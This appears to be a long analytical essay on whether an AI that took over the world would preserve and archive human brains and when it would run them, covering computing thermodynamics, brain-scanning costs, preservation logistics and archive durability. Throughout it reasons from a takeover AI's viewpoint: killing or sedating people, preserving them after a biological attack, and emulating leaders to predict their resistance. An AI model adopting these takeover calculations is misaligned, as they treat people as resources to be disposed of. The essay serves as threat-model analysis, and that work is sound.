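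Most computing doesn't have to erase anything. A computer can store every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run backwards until its memory is blank again. But every real machine makes occasional errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits, as does preparing fresh memory. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any civilization will eventually run out of energy for these erasures.

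The coldest thing widely available to absorb heat is the cosmic microwave background, which is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature halves each time the distances between galaxies double. The accelerating expansion also produces a faint radiation that doesn't cool, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Once the background has cooled to that level, erasing a bit will take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today. By this estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could power now.

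Sandberg and colleagues expect the background to reach this floor in about 1.4 trillion years. They also suggest an earlier date to start computing, in about 270 billion years, when the background reaches a hundred-millionth of a degree. Below that temperature, most errors would come from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that should hold it, and more cooling wouldn't prevent them. If distances double every 12 billion years, as Ord estimates, the background would reach the two temperatures in 1.2 trillion and 340 billion years, so the paper's dates are roughly right.

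Without a floor on the energy each computation needs, a joule would always power more computing next year than this year. A civilization that wanted as much computing as possible should then always wait another year, so it would never compute anything or run anyone in its archive. This is the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The floor gives the civilization a reason to stop waiting.

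A civilization that started a few billion years early would also lose a lot of computing, even though that time is a tiny part of its future. The gain from waiting grows exponentially, so energy used before the last stretch of cooling yields far less computing than energy used after it.

The full factor of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice, because computing produces heat. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilization the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light-years). If it used up its ordinary matter before that matter decayed, in perhaps 10³³ years, its own heat would keep it at about 8 millionths of a degree above absolute zero, only about 360,000 times colder than today's cosmic background. To cool to a hundred-millionth of a degree, the whole civilization would have to run on about 10 billion watts, the output of a large power plant. The gain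 would then be a factor of about 270 million. Anyone running on such a computer would think extremely slowly by outside clocks, though they wouldn't notice.

For archived people, the absolute amounts matter more than the ratios. The table gives the power needed to run all eight billion at full speed, assuming each operation erases eight bits.

| Computer | Temperature | Power to run everyone |
|---|---|---|
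| Today's chips | Room temperature | 2.7 terawatts |
| At Landauer's limit | Room temperature | 180 kilowatts |
| At Landauer's limit | Today's background, 2.7 degrees | 1.7 kilowatts |
| At Landauer's limit, in 270 billion years | A hundred-millionth of a degree | 6 millionths of a watt |
| At Landauer's limit, in 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ watts |

Nobody knows how close to the limit a real computer can get. But nearly all of the power an AI could save would come from better computers. After that, waiting more than a trillion years would save at most 1.7 kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater uses.

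### Disorder can go somewhere else

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the argument for waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett had shown in 1973 how a computer could run without erasing its intermediate results. Hanson wrote in his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that Sandberg and his co-authors "get the physics of computation wrong".

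The disagreement is about where the disorder from erasing bits goes. Physicists measure disorder as *entropy*. An object's *negentropy* is the difference between its current entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Bennett and colleagues argue that negentropy is the resource a civilization uses up when it erases bits, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. A civilization that saves its negentropy for a trillion years therefore can't erase any more bits with it than it can today.

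They first build a simple model in which Sandberg's conclusion is correct. It has a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a store of energy and a background that slowly cools. The energy store can do work but can't absorb entropy, so all the entropy from the memory has to go into the background. Erasing *N* bits then takes *NkT* ln 2 of work, where *T* is the background temperature, so a civilization does better to wait until *T* is lower.

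The real universe has many other places to put entropy. Suppose that a civilization has one hot object and one cold one. It can run a heat engine between them and use the engine's work to move entropy out of the memory and into the cold object. This can go on until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*) / ln 2

where *S* is the entropy of the two objects together at the start, *S*ₘₐₓ is their entropy when they have reached the same temperature, and both are in units of *k*. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in the formula. Nothing has gone into the background, so the civilization has given up none of the extra computing it might get from a colder sky later.

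Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting benefits a civilization only after it has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy on its own, as stars do when they shine into empty space. It must also have used up that matter, so that everything is at one temperature and can do no more work. Today's universe is far from that state.

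After that, a civilization could still use the difference between its matter and the colder background, and then patience would pay. If the matter is at temperature *T*ᵣ and the background at *T*, the number of bits that it can erase is proportional to

*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)

Suppose the matter starts at twice the temperature of the background, and the background then cools a thousandfold. A civilization that immediately erases as many bits as it can gets 0.31 units of erasure. Using each small temperature difference that appears afterward adds almost nothing, because the number of bits erased each time depends on the square of the difference. A civilization that waits until the cooling ends gets about 1,990 units, or 6,500 times as many.

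Even then, the civilization could put off the need to wait by using a little insulating material to build a large empty box that traps some of the background radiation. The box would be a new cold object to move entropy into, and the civilization could keep building more while it had matter left. A cooling sky is therefore no reason for an AI to stop computing, though it is another reason to claim matter quickly.

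Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly, although the model is their own. He had stated the argument's key assumption in Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, where he said that waiting is best "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues answer that there are ordinary entropy sinks all around us.

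Sandberg and colleagues also note in passing that the largest black holes are already far colder than the cosmic background radiation. By their formula, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, about 26,000 light-years away, is more than a hundred trillion times colder than the background is today. An AI that could get its waste heat into that black hole would, within tens of thousands of years, have much of the advantage of waiting. However, heat would flow into it very slowly at such low temperatures, and the gas around it is hot.

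Bennett and colleagues seem to have the better argument about thermodynamics, but their model is also idealized. They assume that the civilization can compute almost reversibly. They leave open how well anything can insulate over such long times, how slowly heat would flow in a nearly empty universe, and whether waiting would still bring any benefit in a more realistic cosmology. They also point out that a computer produces more entropy the faster it runs, because of a kind of friction that Sandberg's paper leaves out.

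An AI's first computers, unlike the ones in their model, would run hot and send their waste heat straight into the sky, which would reduce the computing the AI could do later. That is a reason for the AI to put off running people until it has much better computers, but not to wait for a colder universe once it has them.

### Other objections to waiting

Commenters on a LessWrong post that shares the paper's title, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, also objected that a civilization would discount such a distant reward, if only because its theory of the universe might be wrong. One thought that patient civilizations would lose out to those that grow as fast as they can. Someone answering a forum question about who was right, *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy*, suggested that an AI might need the results of its computing early, to learn how the universe will end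 and perhaps to change that.

The dates also depend on how the universe ends. If dark energy grew stronger and tore everything apart, Sandberg and colleagues say, a civilization should use its energy before then. If dark energy faded away, the faint radiation that sets the temperature floor would fade with it. They think a civilization should then wait until matter or black holes begin to decay, or until its own heat matters more than the background's. For ordinary matter, that could mean waiting at least 10³⁴ years. If the universe collapsed, the background would heat up again, and computing would take the least energy around when the universe was largest.

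### Would an AI keep people waiting for a trillion years?

If Bennett and colleagues are right, running people uses as much negentropy now as it would later. An AI with good computers and any wish to run people would gain nothing by leaving them in the archive, and would lose by it only if it was impatient or worried about losing the archive. By the time the AI had a thermodynamic reason to wait, it would have used up everything within reach, including whatever it was ever going to use to run people.

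If Sandberg and his co-authors are right, the length of the shortage depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as much computing as possible would lose up to 10³⁰ later operations for each one it does now, so it might not run anyone for 270 billion years or more. The archive would have to last about twenty times the present age of the universe, or a hundred times if the AI waited until the sky was as cold as it will get.

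An AI that measures its losses as a share of what it has would have very little reason to wait, whichever side is right. At Landauer's limit and today's background temperature, running everyone for 80 years would take about 4 × 10¹² joules, the energy in 47 milligrams of matter. Suppose that the AI owned only the sun, and that running people was worth a billionth of everything it cared about. It would then do better to wait for a colder universe only if the chance of losing the archive or its interest in people in the meantime was less than about one in 10²⁵. Even running everyone for a trillion years would take only the energy in about 600 tonnes of matter.

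Stars already waste far more than that. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass by shining, and conclude that a patient civilization needn't collect the light. An AI that followed their advice could run everyone on a tiny part of the sunlight it didn't collect, and have just as much left for the cold future. An AI that wanted all the energy would collect the light and store it, as *Hidden universal expansion*, a post by one of the paper's authors, seems to expect. It says that even a sleeping civilization should have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. Such an AI would have no spare sunlight, and would probably be the last to run anyone.

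## What must be done at once to make an archive, and how long could it last?

An AI could wait as long as it liked to run archived minds, but it would first have to make the archive. If it killed people or let them die, it would have to scan or preserve their brains before they decayed. That work would fall in the first months after a takeover, when the AI had the fewest robots and the most uses for them. It could scan everyone's brain immediately, preserve the tissue and scan it later, or keep people alive until scanning took fewer resources.

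### Scanning everyone at once

Mapping a brain down to its synapses destroys the brain. Researchers fix it with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

In mammals, nobody has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre this way. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, more than 150 scientists worked for seven years on the mouse sample that the MICrONS project finished in 2025. They cut it into 25,000 slices, found 523 million synapses and produced a file of 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes). Researchers have also mapped a human sample of about the same size, but they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000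 neurons, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Projects now under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3 per cent of a mouse brain.

Complete maps exist only for tiny animals. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners completed a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the map took about ten years and covers more than 166,000 neurons, which fit into 0.054 cubic millimetres. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Januszewski explains that a generative model smoothed over the gaps where the team had cut the tissue into blocks. That is fine for a wiring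 map, but in an archive of a person the tissue in those gaps would be a guess.

A human brain has about 1.4 million times the volume of the mouse sample. At the same data density, a scan of it would take up 2.3 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), which agrees with the 2–2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues expect. Enough microscope time is harder to get than enough storage. Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain that, scaled up by volume, comes to about 300,000 microscope-years for one human brain and more than two quadrillion for eight billion.

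Cost estimates vary more, because prices are falling fast. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030 and puts a whole human brain within reach at $100 billion. Scaling up the Wellcome Trust's imaging costs gives $600–900 billion. Faster imaging is still spreading. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on a project led by Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for a fruit fly map. Even at $100 billion a person, scanning everyone would cost about seven million years of the world's present economic output.

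An AI wouldn't need human proofreaders and would surely invent better methods. But the chips to run one person cost only about $26,000 today. To match that, the price of scanning would have to fall to about three ten-millionths of a dollar per neuron, more than 300 million times below the zebrafish figure. An AI can't run anyone it hasn't scanned, so with anything like present methods the scan would delay its growth far more than the emulation would. This strengthens the case for waiting. It also means that the date when an AI could first afford to run people may depend more on the cost of scanning than on the cost of computing.

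Future machines might close the gap. Merkle's *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018) describes a scanner that would touch a frozen brain with an array of molecule-sized tips, one every 100 nanometres, and strip it away layer by layer while recording every atom. He calculates that it would finish a brain in about 100 days if each pass removed a nanometre. If each pass removed a tenth of a nanometre, the figure he uses for his data estimates, it would take about three years. One brain would need a trillion tips, and nobody has built such a machine.

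Merkle also allows 10¹⁵ joules to analyse each scan, assuming computers hundreds of millions of times more efficient than today's. Analysing scans of eight billion people would take as much energy as the world now uses in 14,000 years, but a finished Dyson swarm would collect that much in a fiftieth of a second. The AI could therefore put off the analysis, as long as it kept the raw data or the brains.

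### Preserving the tissue

There are two ways to stop a brain from decaying without scanning it. One is cryopreservation. In the best cases, a team restarts the circulation when the heart stops, cools the body to just above freezing, pumps in a medical antifreeze and stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. According to *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, the oldest organization offering this has run continuously for 53 years. The other way is to pump in aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, which link proteins together so that they can't fall apart. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation treats the brain with aldehydes before cooling it.

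The materials wouldn't hold an AI back. Ten litres of dilute formaldehyde solution for each person would come to 80 million cubic metres, about the volume of oil the world burns in five days. It would contain about three million tonnes of formaldehyde, a fraction of a year's production. Cooling the brains with liquid nitrogen would use about as much electricity as the world generates in six hours. The brains, packed together, would fill a cube 225 metres on each side.

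Robots would be much scarcer. Suppose a robot takes four hours to find, open and perfuse one person, and works 8,000 hours a year.

| Robots | Time to preserve eight billion people |
|---|---|
| 16,000, the number of humanoid robots made in 2025 | 250 years |
| 500,000, about the most that the supply of gears allows in a year | 8 years |
| 20 million, as in Binder's model after four years of growth | 10 weeks |
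| 2 billion | 18 hours |

With 20 million robots, preserving everyone would therefore delay the AI's growth by up to ten weeks, if robots limited that growth. Running everyone once the AI has 100 times the computers they need would delay it by only five days. At Ord's rate, a ten-week delay would lose the AI about 40 parts in a trillion of the affectable universe.

An AI that accepted such a loss must value having people at least as much as what it gave up. It would want to start running them as soon as scanning took few resources and running them delayed it by only a few hours, unless it was nearly certain that it could still run them much later. So the more an AI gives up to make the archive while resources are scarce, the less likely it is to leave everyone archived for a million years. The exception would be an AI that could only use people much later, for instance by selling them to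 aliens.

### After a violent takeover

The robots in *AI 2027* scan people's brains only after the biological attack, but a dead brain soon becomes hard to preserve. Once blood stops flowing, clots form and block the vessels that the preservative must pass through, and the cells start to break down. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie note in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) that in the animal experiments with the best results, the procedure began under deep anaesthesia, before the heart had stopped.

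If everyone died on the same day, the AI would need about 1.3 billion robots to preserve them all within 24 hours. Freezing each brain without antifreeze might take ten minutes, which would cut the number to 56 million, but ice crystals would damage the cells. Merkle thinks a scan of every atom could recover many brains that look unrecoverable today, but reconstruction takes more computing as the damage increases, and at some point the data fit more than one possible original.

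The AI could avoid much of this by sedating people and preserving them in batches, but it would lose the surprise that might have won it the war. A nuclear war would destroy many people's brains before the AI could preserve them. An AI in a hurry might preserve only a sample of people. The 16,000 robots made in 2025 could preserve a million people in about eleven days.

### How cold does the archive have to be?

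Supporters of Nectome, which uses aldehydes, claim that its preserved brains will keep indefinitely at temperatures found naturally on Earth, such as in Arctic permafrost. The chemistry supports a weaker claim. A reaction with activation energy *E*, the energy molecules need in order to react, runs at a rate proportional to

exp(−*E*/*RT*)

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature above absolute zero. For typical values of *E*, between 50 and 100 kilojoules per mole, decay at −10 °C is between 10 and 100 times slower than at room temperature. If a fixed brain stayed readable for a century on a shelf, it would last between 1,000 and 10,000 years in permafrost. Aldehydes also don't bind most fats, which make up the membranes of cells, so the membranes may be the first part to go.

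Permafrost would protect stored people from power cuts or the collapse of the company storing them. It would help less after a takeover, because an AI that covered the land with solar panels and factories would probably melt it. But the AI could use colder places, such as craters near the Moon's poles that get no sunlight and stay close to −200 °C or below. By the same formula, decay at −196 °C is slower by a factor of at least 10²⁵, so ordinary chemistry effectively stops.

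Radiation would still damage the frozen tissue. Protein crystals cooled with liquid nitrogen lose half of their X-ray signal after a dose of roughly 20 million grays, the unit of absorbed radiation. Natural background radiation delivers about a thousandth of a gray a year, so it would take 20 billion years to reach that dose. If the AI buried the brains deep in ice or rock with little radioactivity, most of the remaining radiation would come from radioactive potassium in the tissue itself, which would deliver around 300,000 grays in total before decaying away. Frozen tissue could therefore last for billions of years, as long as nothing warmed it. A large store also warms slowly. With a metre of ordinary insulation, the 225-metre cube would take about eight years without refrigeration to reach −130 °C, though the brains near the outside would warm much sooner.

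### Would the memories still be there?

A brain can stop working for a while without losing its long-term memories. *Structural brain preservation* cites an operation in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and avalanche victims who recovered after their hearts had stopped in the cold. Short-term memory probably depends on activity that preservation stops, so an archived person might not remember their last minutes. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment where worms kept learned behaviour after freezing and revival. But one of the paper's authors ran that experiment, nobody has independently repeated it, and a worm has about 300 neurons.

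Scientists disagree widely about whether the same would hold for a preserved human brain. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie report a survey of 312 neuroscientists from August to October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents had to assume that a laboratory animal's brain had been perfectly preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation and would stay preserved forever. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode "at least some long-term memories".

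Respondents also gave a median probability of 40 per cent that the preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other animals of the species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that particular animal's brain cells.

Answers to the memory-decoding question clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, which the median doesn't show. Only 12 per cent of the invited memory researchers and 7 per cent of the other invited scientists replied. The invitation didn't mention preservation, so enthusiasts for it are less likely to have been overrepresented.

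Doctors were less hopeful when the same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online network for doctors. The researchers described an elderly patient whom a team preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing the brain intact down to its synapses. They asked how likely it was that enough of the information behind memory and personality remained for revival to become possible, "even in the distant future". The median answer was 25.5 per cent, and 47 per cent of the doctors found the general idea of revival implausible. One of the researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer, though the median they reported does little to promote preservation.

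Both surveys assumed near-perfect preservation, so their estimates are too optimistic for anyone preserved hours after a biological attack. They also measure only opinion, and an AI could learn more by preserving animals, emulating them and testing their memories. These doubts make an archive less valuable, but they give the AI little reason to run people early, because an emulation made at once would also come from a dead, preserved brain.

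The disagreement about what to record is a good reason to keep tissue rather than scans. McGovern Institute scientists point out that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate a brain, because it doesn't show the connections' chemistry or how they behave in use. Developers have made a simulation of the fruit fly's wiring play the video game DOOM, but they had to decide which neurons would control which buttons. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, describes a continuing dispute over how much of the brain's inner workings an emulation must reproduce. In the neuroscientist survey, most respondents thought that reading out a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss. A hasty scan would leave out whatever its designers thought unimportant, while preserved tissue would let the AI choose the level of detail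 later, when it knows more.

### Keeping people alive until scanning is cheap

An AI that kept people alive could preserve them as they died instead of all at once. About 170,000 people die each day, and if each preservation took one robot four hours, some 31,000 robots could preserve all of them. The AI could also record people's brain activity while they were alive, which the neuroscientists thought would make a faithful emulation more likely.

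It is unclear how long the AI would have to wait. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human emulation is likely a few decades away, while the median neuroscientist in the survey gave a 50% chance of one by about 2125. But these forecasts are about human researchers, and the AI might need only years if its takeover led to explosive growth.

People living outdoors grow food with sunlight, but they also occupy land that the AI wants. Moving them into shelters would take little material. Even at 300 tonnes of structure and shielding per person, it would use less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. Feeding them there would be harder. Crops turn only a few per cent of light into food, so growing it under lamps might take ten kilowatts per person. For eight billion people, that is 80 terawatts, about thirty times what running them as emulations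 would take on today's chips. Preserving people therefore becomes more attractive to the AI as soon as it wants their land.

Living people would also still pose the threat that worries Soares. If the takeover turned into a long war, the AI might be unable to protect them. It could reduce the risk by preserving most people early and keeping a smaller number alive, but it would then need many of the robots it had hoped to do without.

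### How big is the file?

The size of the archive depends on what the AI keeps from the brain scans. The table assumes 86 billion neurons per brain. Its last column gives the archive's weight if the AI stored it in DNA at about 200 petabytes per gram, the density researchers have reached in laboratory tests.

| What the AI keeps | One brain | Eight billion brains | Weight at DNA density |
|---|---|---|---|
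| Raw images at a resolution of 10 nanometres | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 2 × 10³¹ bytes | 100 million tonnes |
| The same images, compressed 128 times | 16–22 exabytes | 1.5 × 10²⁹ bytes | 750,000 tonnes |
| A working model at 15–30 kilobytes per neuron | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 1.5 × 10²⁵ bytes | 75 tonnes |
| One byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 8 × 10²³ bytes | 4 tonnes |

An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes. The compression figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who report that recent AI methods shrink microscope images by up to 128 times, though compression that strong loses some detail. The 15–30 kilobytes are their estimate of the memory needed to simulate a mouse neuron, and human neurons might need more because they have more synapses. The AI could also save space by storing only one copy of the biology that people share.

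Eight billion brains weigh about 11 million tonnes, so the raw images would be heavier than the brains even if they were stored as densely as data in DNA. A record of every atom would be heavier still. Merkle estimates that it takes about 200 bits to record the position, type and orientation of one molecule. Even a memory that stored one bit per atom would therefore need about 200 atoms to describe a water molecule, which has three. Tissue is the more compact archive until the AI knows which details it can discard.

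Storing the data would also be a burden at first. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that petabyte datasets already strain researchers' storage and backup systems. At a byte per synapse and perhaps $15 a terabyte, one copy of everyone would fill 27 billion 30-terabyte hard drives and cost about $12 trillion, roughly a seventeenth of the price of the chips needed to run everyone. Storing the compressed brain images would cost almost 200,000 times as much as that copy. While resources were scarce, an AI would probably keep frozen brains and very little data.

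### Copies and errors

A frozen brain can't be backed up, so each year's damage adds to the last. Data can last much longer, because the AI can compare copies and repair them. Suppose that each copy of a person's file has a hazard rate λ, the chance per year that it is lost, and that the AI checks all *n* copies at intervals of τ years and replaces any that are missing. If the losses are independent, the file disappears only when every copy fails within the same interval. The chance of that per year is about

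λⁿ τⁿ⁻¹

The table uses a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for each copy.

| Copies | Checked | Yearly chance of losing one person's file | Files lost, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1 in 100 | 80 million a year |
| 2 | every year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 a year |
| 3 | every year | 1 in a million | 8,000 a year |
| 3 | every month | 1 in 144 million | 56 a year |
| 6 | every year | 1 in a trillion | 1 every 125 years |
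| 6 | every month | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 1 every 31 million years |

With six copies checked monthly, an archive would lose about 9,000 of its eight billion people over 270 billion years, by which time the universe would be cold enough for Sandberg's purposes. Checking uses little power. A 30-terabyte drive takes about 33 hours to read in full, so reading every drive once a year would take less than a gigawatt on average for each copy of the archive, or about a three-thousandth of the power needed to run everyone.

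The AI could get similar protection with less storage by using an error-correcting code. It might turn each file into fourteen pieces, any ten of which are enough to rebuild it, and keep the pieces in different places. Together they would take up 1.4 times the space of the original file, while three full copies would take up three times. If each piece has a 1 per cent chance of loss per year and the AI checks and repairs the archive annually, it would lose a file only if five or more pieces failed in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 5 million per year, compared with 1 in a million for three full copies.

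All these figures assume that copies fail independently. If a single event that destroys every copy has a chance μ per year, the total hazard rate is roughly μ + λⁿτⁿ⁻¹, and adding copies cannot bring it below μ. If such an event happens once in a million years, going from three copies to six, with annual checks, would only halve the hazard rate, and the archive would last about a million years on average.

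Distant copies help protect against disasters that strike one place, such as an asteroid or a war within one solar system. An AI could send a copy to another star by laser after its probes had built something there to receive it. But if the nearest other copy is ten light-years away, requesting and receiving a replacement takes twenty years, and with τ that long, six copies at separate stars would do about as well as three checked every year at home. It would be better to keep several copies at each star, check those often, and use the distant ones only when a whole site is lost. Even then, every site might run the same faulty repair software or receive the same order to delete its copies to free up space.

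## Does waiting suit every reason an AI might have to run people?

An AI with a well-kept archive could run people in a decade or in a billion years, and its choice would depend on why it wanted to run them. Some uses for people would lose their value within months of a takeover and others might gain value with time, but the argument for waiting assumes that running people is worth the same whenever the AI does it.

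Let *V*₀ be the value to the AI of running people now, and *V*₁ the value of running them later. With the other symbols as before (*c* for the cost of running people at once, *s* for the cost of storage and *p* for the chance that the archive and the motive both last), waiting is better when

*c* > *V*₀ − *pV*₁ + *s*

If *V*₁ equals *V*₀, the inequality is the same as before. If *V*₁ is zero, the AI runs people now or never. If *V*₀ is zero, the AI has no reason to run anyone yet, however many spare computers it has, and it keeps an archive only if *pV*₁ is larger than *s*.

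### Uses that expire

For an AI that is indifferent to humans and has no use for them, both values are zero, but it might still archive people as insurance. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares's argument leaves out people's possible value for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond to their deaths. An archive would address much of that objection. But such an AI would run someone only if it turned out to need them, so most of the people it stored would probably never be run.

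An AI that wanted to predict how people would resist it would need emulations before or during the takeover, since no resistance would remain once everyone was dead or archived. The harder people were to defeat, the longer the emulations would be useful for this. According to *My response to AI 2027* (2025), technologies already under development would make a victory as clean as the one in the AI 2027 scenario much harder.

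The AI wouldn't need to emulate many people. It could run 10,000 copies of one general on about 5,000 H100s to see how he would react to 10,000 different offers. But scanning his brain would take about 300,000 microscope-years with today's equipment. An AI in the middle of a war would probably learn more from reading the general's emails and talking to him. So the use that most needs early emulations comes when the AI is least able to make them.

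An AI might also need people's skills. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed the people who maintain the power grid and make GPUs would destroy the system it depends on. The AI couldn't be confident of replacing them until it had tested itself on all their tasks. Having robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough, because many people have good hands and still can't do those jobs.

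Emulated technicians would be a poor substitute for living ones. Ten million of them would take up about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and they would still need robot bodies to do physical work. An AI that still needed technicians would do better to keep living ones alive until its robots had learned the jobs. After that, it would need them only if something broke that the robots couldn't fix, and archived engineers would again be insurance against that.

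### Uses that can wait

The AI in *AI 2027* keeps its brain scans partly for study, which can wait because its makers' history won't change while they are in storage. The AI will also have better tools for examining the scans later, so *V*₁ is probably larger than *V*₀. The main deadline would be meeting aliens. Humans are the only technological species the AI knows, so it might want to learn from them how evolved minds bargain and fight before it has to deal with others. If the grabby aliens estimate is right, it has at least a couple of hundred million years to do this.

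Studying humans might not require running many of them, though. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait or opinion is to within about one percentage point. If the AI ran only that many, each person in an archive of eight billion would have a 1 in 800,000 chance of being run. It would need to run many more if it wanted to reconstruct particular events or whole societies.

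Even if an AI did run the people it archived, they might not have good lives. A commenter on a post about MIRI's communications strategy imagined AIs simulating people "like pets for a day every billion years". An AI that did this would be running its archive, but few people would choose to live that way.

An AI that hoped to sell people to aliens would need only an archive that somebody would buy, and the buyer would decide whether to run anyone. The AI would have no reason to run emulations early, except perhaps a few to test that the scans work. It could wait until it met a buyer, or just until it heard from one, since it could send the scans by laser.

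If an AI planned to sell human minds, a buyer who wanted real ones would want proof. An AI could invent eight billion human-like minds more easily than it could preserve eight billion real ones, and a buyer couldn't tell from the files alone which it had done. Frozen tissue and the ruins of Earth would be better evidence. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep these as well as the scans, but still no reason to run anyone.

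The buyer might, however, prefer people who had gone on living. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, suggested in an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that future humans or aliens might place considerable value on keeping human civilization going. A society that had continued for a million years would be worth more to such a buyer than minds archived in the year of the takeover, so an AI would lose by waiting.

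A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes thought such a trade unlikely. He put the chance that an AI would care about humans because of aliens at 5–10 per cent, counting both future sales and deals made without contact. He thought the aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, so that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for the loss of us. He put the chance that an AI would care about humans because of its training at only about 1 per cent.

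A commenter from MIRI was more pessimistic. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that the AI would store no brain-states for long. If it did store them for trade, he gave less than a 1 per cent chance that it would both meet willing aliens and make a trade that led to a flourishing human civilization.

### An AI that thinks someone is testing it

A stranger motive is the fear of being tested. Christiano suggests in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who value their survival could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had just taken over the world couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, so it might treat people well.

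Waiting would suit this AI badly. Its testers probably have enough computing power to simulate one planet for a few years, but probably not an expansion across billions of galaxies. The AI should therefore expect the test to end early, while it still had few computers. At that point, an AI that planned to run its archive in a million years would look just like one that never planned to. It would do better to leave people alive, or to run some of them straight away. If it did neither, it could build a machine that would automatically start running people on a fixed date, and hope that the testers inspected it.

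This motive depends on the AI taking such reasoning seriously. Soares says a related idea, that agents who think alike should cooperate without making contact, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

### Does the wait harm anyone?

An AI that cared slightly about people would want to know whether waiting was bad for them. They wouldn't experience the wait. If the AI ran everyone together, they would wake up with their families and friends, but someone it ran alone would have lost all of theirs.

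Waiting could even be good for the archived people if the AI has only a small, fixed budget for them. Suppose it is willing to set aside enough computers to run eight million people. If it invests those computers for ten years instead, and they double every year, it can then run all eight billion.

The harm lies in the growing risk that they never run at all. Let *h* be the yearly hazard rate for losing either the archive or the AI's interest in people, and *g* the growth rate of the AI's computers. Let *C*(*t*) be the cost of running people from year *t*, which falls at the rate *g* as computers become plentiful. If the AI plans to start in year *t*, the plan is worth

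e^(−*ht*) × [*V* − *C*(*t*)]

The AI does best to start when

*C*(*t*) = *hV*/(*g* + *h*)

It should keep waiting until the cost of running people has fallen to a small share of their value, about *h*/*g*. A risk of loss therefore works like impatience that applies only to people. The table shows how long this AI would keep waiting after running people first became worthwhile (when *C* equals *V*), assuming that computers double every year.

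| Yearly chance of losing the archive or the motive | Further wait | Chance of loss during that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 years | 1 in 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 years | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in a million | 19 years | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 29 years | 1 in 34 million |

Making the archive ten million times safer adds only about 23 years to the wait. An AI that cares about the people in its archive therefore has a reason to wait for decades, but it has a reason to wait for a million years only if it expects computing to keep getting cheaper for that long. If computing stopped getting cheaper sooner, the AI would have a reason to start running them then.

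Other kinds of goodwill might not lead an AI to run anyone. Greenblatt describes one kind as a generalization of an ordinary rule: if you wouldn't have harmed me and sparing you takes little, I won't harm you. Humans who had defeated a dangerous AI might well have kept a copy of it and never run it. An AI that followed the rule strictly could likewise archive people, never run them, and consider its obligation met.

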